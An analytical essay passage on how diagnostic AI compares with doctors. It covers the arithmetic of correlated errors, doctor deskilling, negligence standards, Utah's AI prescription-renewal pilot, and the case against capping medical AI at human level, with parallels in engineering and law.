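Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later trial by the same group, in which 92 doctors decided what to do next for five patients, for example whether to biopsy a lung mass at once or order more scans. Half of the doctors used a chatbot, and the other half had only the internet and medical references. The chatbot alone did better than the doctors without it. Unlike in the group's earlier work, the doctors who used the chatbot did no worse than the chatbot alone, but they didn't measurably improve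 on it either.

Cohen also reports that doctors gained most when they and the AI followed a structured procedure. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports a meta-analysis in which language models raised diagnostic accuracy, but by much less than the industry claims. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time without making them more accurate. How doctors use an AI may matter about as much as how good it is.

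### Why different mistakes help

A small calculation shows why. The figures are invented. Suppose a doctor and an AI each get 15% of diagnoses wrong. If the chance that one errs is *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

When the errors are independent (*r* = 0), both are wrong in 2.25% of cases. When *r* is 0.5, because the same patients tend to mislead them both, both are wrong in about 8.6% of cases.

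If exactly one of them is wrong, they disagree, and someone has to choose between their answers. This happens in 25.5% of cases with independent errors and 12.75% with a correlation of 0.5. If the pair chooses the right answer in a share *s* of these disagreements, its total error rate is

P(both wrong) + (1 − *s*) × P(exactly one wrong).

The next table compares these pairs with a doctor who works with an AI that errs in only 5% of cases. The figures are based on the assumption that the doctor and AI can't find the right diagnosis when both start out wrong.

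| Disagreements resolved correctly | AI errs in 15%, independent errors | AI errs in 15%, correlation 0.5 | AI errs in 5%, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| 75% | 8.6% | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

A doctor and a human-level AI working together can therefore outperform the AI with a 5% error rate working alone, as long as their errors are independent and they resolve at least 90% of their disagreements correctly. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they can't outperform it even if they resolve every disagreement correctly.

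The last column may explain the result of the 2024 trial. When the better AI and the doctor disagree, the AI is right about 77% of the time. A doctor who always deferred to the AI would match its error rate of 5%, while one who sided with herself in half of their disagreements would have an error rate of 10%. To do better than the AI, a doctor has to recognise most of its rare mistakes without rejecting many of its good answers, which is hard if she has seldom seen it fail.

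When a test such as a biopsy can show who is right, the pair will resolve nearly every disagreement correctly, but about a quarter of patients will need the test. That may be worthwhile for a suspected cancer but not for a sore throat. Where no test exists, the pair has to rely on judgement, and a hospital has little reason to assume that this judgement is more than 75% accurate.

The calculation is also a reason not to build a human-level AI by training it to imitate doctors. A system that learns from doctors' records will probably learn many of their misconceptions, so its errors will be correlated with theirs. Human-like mistakes are easier for people to anticipate, as with the chess program Allie, but a second opinion is least useful when it is prone to the same mistakes as the first. A hospital that wants a good second opinion should look for an AI that also learned from other data,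 such as biopsy results or what happened to patients later.

### What happens to the doctor's skill

A doctor who uses AI every day may also get worse at working without it. Suppose her own error rate rises from 15% to 20%, and the share of disagreements she resolves correctly falls from 90% to 80%. If she works with the human-level AI and their errors are independent, the pair's error rate would rise from 4.8% to 8.8%. Most doctors wouldn't notice such a gradual decline in themselves, particularly if the AI caught many of the extra mistakes.

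The decline would matter most when the AI was unavailable or wrong. A better AI makes this harder to manage, because a doctor who agrees with it 95% of the time gets little practice at disagreeing.

A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by giving them some cases without AI. If doctors err in 15% of cases and the AI in 5%, every 1,000 practice cases would produce 100 extra mistakes. It would be safer to have doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. They would still practise, the patient would still benefit from the AI, and the hospital would have a record of how often the doctors and the AI were right. But this would save much less time than AI is supposed to.

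### The human standard in law

When a patient sues a doctor for negligence, the court asks whether the doctor did what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same situation. This standard of care varies in detail from place to place, but it doesn't require doctors to match the best doctor alive. The law therefore sets something like a human-level minimum and no upper limit.

The standard becomes awkward when an AI is better than the doctor. Suppose it recommends a treatment that most of her colleagues wouldn't choose. If the patient is harmed after she follows the advice, she has to explain why she departed from normal practice, whereas if she had ignored it, she could say she did what any competent doctor would have done. She is therefore legally safer using the AI only to confirm what she already thinks, which wastes most of its extra ability.

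This may reverse once good doctors routinely use AI. Competent practice would then include consulting the system, and a doctor would have to justify overruling it. She might defer to it even when she had noticed something it missed. Either way, a rule based on what other doctors do encourages her to do what they do instead of judging the case in front of her.

The standard is also a poor fit for the AI itself, because fault depends on the kind of mistake, not on how often mistakes happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a doctor makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a competent colleague would have avoided ten of them. An AI makes only 50, but they are odd ones, like AMIE's confusion over the date of an operation, and a competent doctor would have avoided 30. Under this standard, the AI would be at fault three times as often as the doctor, despite making 100 fewer mistakes.

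Judging an AI against competent doctors could also make an inferior system too easy to defend. A company with a system that errs in 5% of cases might sell a cheaper one that errs in 15% and argue that it is as good as a doctor. If doctors lose skill by relying on AI, a standard based on what unaided doctors can do would fall too. For systems that handle millions of cases, a regulator could instead set a maximum rate of serious mistakes and lower it as the technology improves.

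### Prescriptions without a doctor

American law has begun to treat AI as something close to a doctor when it comes to prescribing. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah let the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions through a chatbot under its "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which officials can waive laws for companies with promising technology.

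The chatbot confirms who the patient is, looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's health. It can then send a renewal to a pharmacy or pass the patient to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can work alone. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

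A harmed patient can therefore seek compensation from a company and an insurer, which makes the insurance one of the pilot's more sensible features. The review of 250 renewals is less convincing. Even if the doctors found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. That might be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a drug that is dangerous for people with kidney disease.

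Doctronic told Utah that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in all but four of 500 urgent cases (99.2%). The company reviewed all 500 cases itself, and none were prescription renewals. Agreement is also the wrong measure for a system that might be better than doctors. If doctors were wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect AI would score 98%, and one that copied every mistake would score 100%.

The sceptics' best argument is that renewing a prescription can be harder than it looks. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, the physician and legal scholar Daniel Aaron points out that a patient asking for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash. A clinician then has to judge whether the drug is the cause. The AI doesn't need to make that judgement if it reliably sends such patients to a doctor, but it does need to recognise that the symptom might matter. For renewals, knowing when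 to refer a patient is more important than matching a doctor at everything else.

Nobody has settled who should make that judgement about the AI. AP reports that the five people who oversee the programme are AI specialists and none is a doctor. In March 2026, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. But the federal Food and Drug Administration is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's system does. The company wouldn't tell AP whether it had asked the agency for permission. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and Doctronic expected to fully automate the process soon.

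Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts told AP they would accept AI prescribing if it had to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. This would be a reasonable minimum. None of these rules or proposals would stop a system from being better than a doctor.

### What a ceiling would cost patients

Suppose 100,000 people a year develop a serious but treatable disease, and one in ten of those diagnosed too late dies as a result. If a human-level system misses 15% of cases, 1,500 people die each year, compared with 500 if a better system misses 5%. Limiting the system to human level would mean 1,000 more deaths a year from that one disease. These numbers are invented, and no trial has yet shown this kind of reduction in deaths, but even a much smaller one would be a strong reason not to limit the system's diagnostic ability.

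The main argument for limiting an AI doctor to human level is that doctors can check work they could have done themselves. Suppose a faulty update made the better system miss the disease in every member of a group that makes up 12% of patients. If nobody noticed for a year, about 1,140 more people would die, which would cancel the system's benefit. But a human-level system could have the same fault, and doctors might not spot it by reading its explanations one patient at a time. A hospital would do better to track how many patients in each group later turned out to have the disease.

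Diagnosis often allows this kind of check, because a scan, a biopsy or the course of the illness eventually shows who was right. A ceiling is more useful for decisions whose results take years to appear, such as starting a healthy 40-year-old on a drug that might prevent a heart attack at 70, because people may be able to assess only the system's reasoning in time.

The need for clear responsibility is a weaker reason to limit an AI doctor's ability than it seems. A hospital can require a named doctor to approve every decision, but if the AI is usually right and she has two minutes per patient, her approval will add little scrutiny. The AI company could instead take responsibility and insure itself, as Doctronic has, which works as well for a superhuman system as for an average one. The law needs to name someone who can afford to pay damages and has the power to fix the system.

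Aiming to match doctors also risks building their mistakes into the system. A test based on the same doctors' records wouldn't reveal those mistakes, because it would mark them as correct.

For diagnosis, at least, medical AI should match a competent doctor and be allowed to surpass one. The case for limiting how much it does without asking is stronger than the case for limiting its skill. A patient who would rather risk a fall than miss a wedding needs someone to take that preference seriously, and being better at diagnosis doesn't entitle an AI to decide for him.

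### Law and engineering

Much of this applies to engineering. A safer bridge saves lives, as a better diagnosis does, and leaves hardly anyone worse off. Engineers can also check an unfamiliar design without knowing how the AI arrived at it, by calculating the loads another way or testing a model. They can't test for everything, because some problems, such as corrosion, may take 40 years to appear. But they already add safety margins for what they don't know, and could ask for larger ones when a design is unlike anything people have built.

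Law differs from medicine because lawyers often work against each other. A superhuman litigator may help a company win cases it ought to lose, whereas a superhuman diagnostician can help one patient without making anyone else sicker. Giving both sides the same legal system would help, though it wouldn't make a weak case strong. Limiting AI to near human level makes more sense in court than in a clinic, provided the limit applies to both sides.

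Superhuman accuracy is also harder to define in law than in medicine. A biopsy can prove every doctor in a hospital wrong, but a disputed contract means, in practice, what a court decides it means. Past decisions are part of the law, so an AI lawyer has to know them and often follow them, including some that were unjust. Developers can try to remove inherited human errors from a medical AI's training, but some of the errors in law are binding until a court or legislature changes them.

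The calculation about different mistakes also applies to engineering and law. Two engineers who trust the same faulty formula will approve the same faulty beam, and an AI that learned from their drawings probably will too. Disagreements are easier to resolve in engineering, where someone can usually run a test. A lawyer who disagrees with an AI about how a judge will rule may have to wait for the judgment to find out who was right, and by then her client has already followed either her advice or the AI's.
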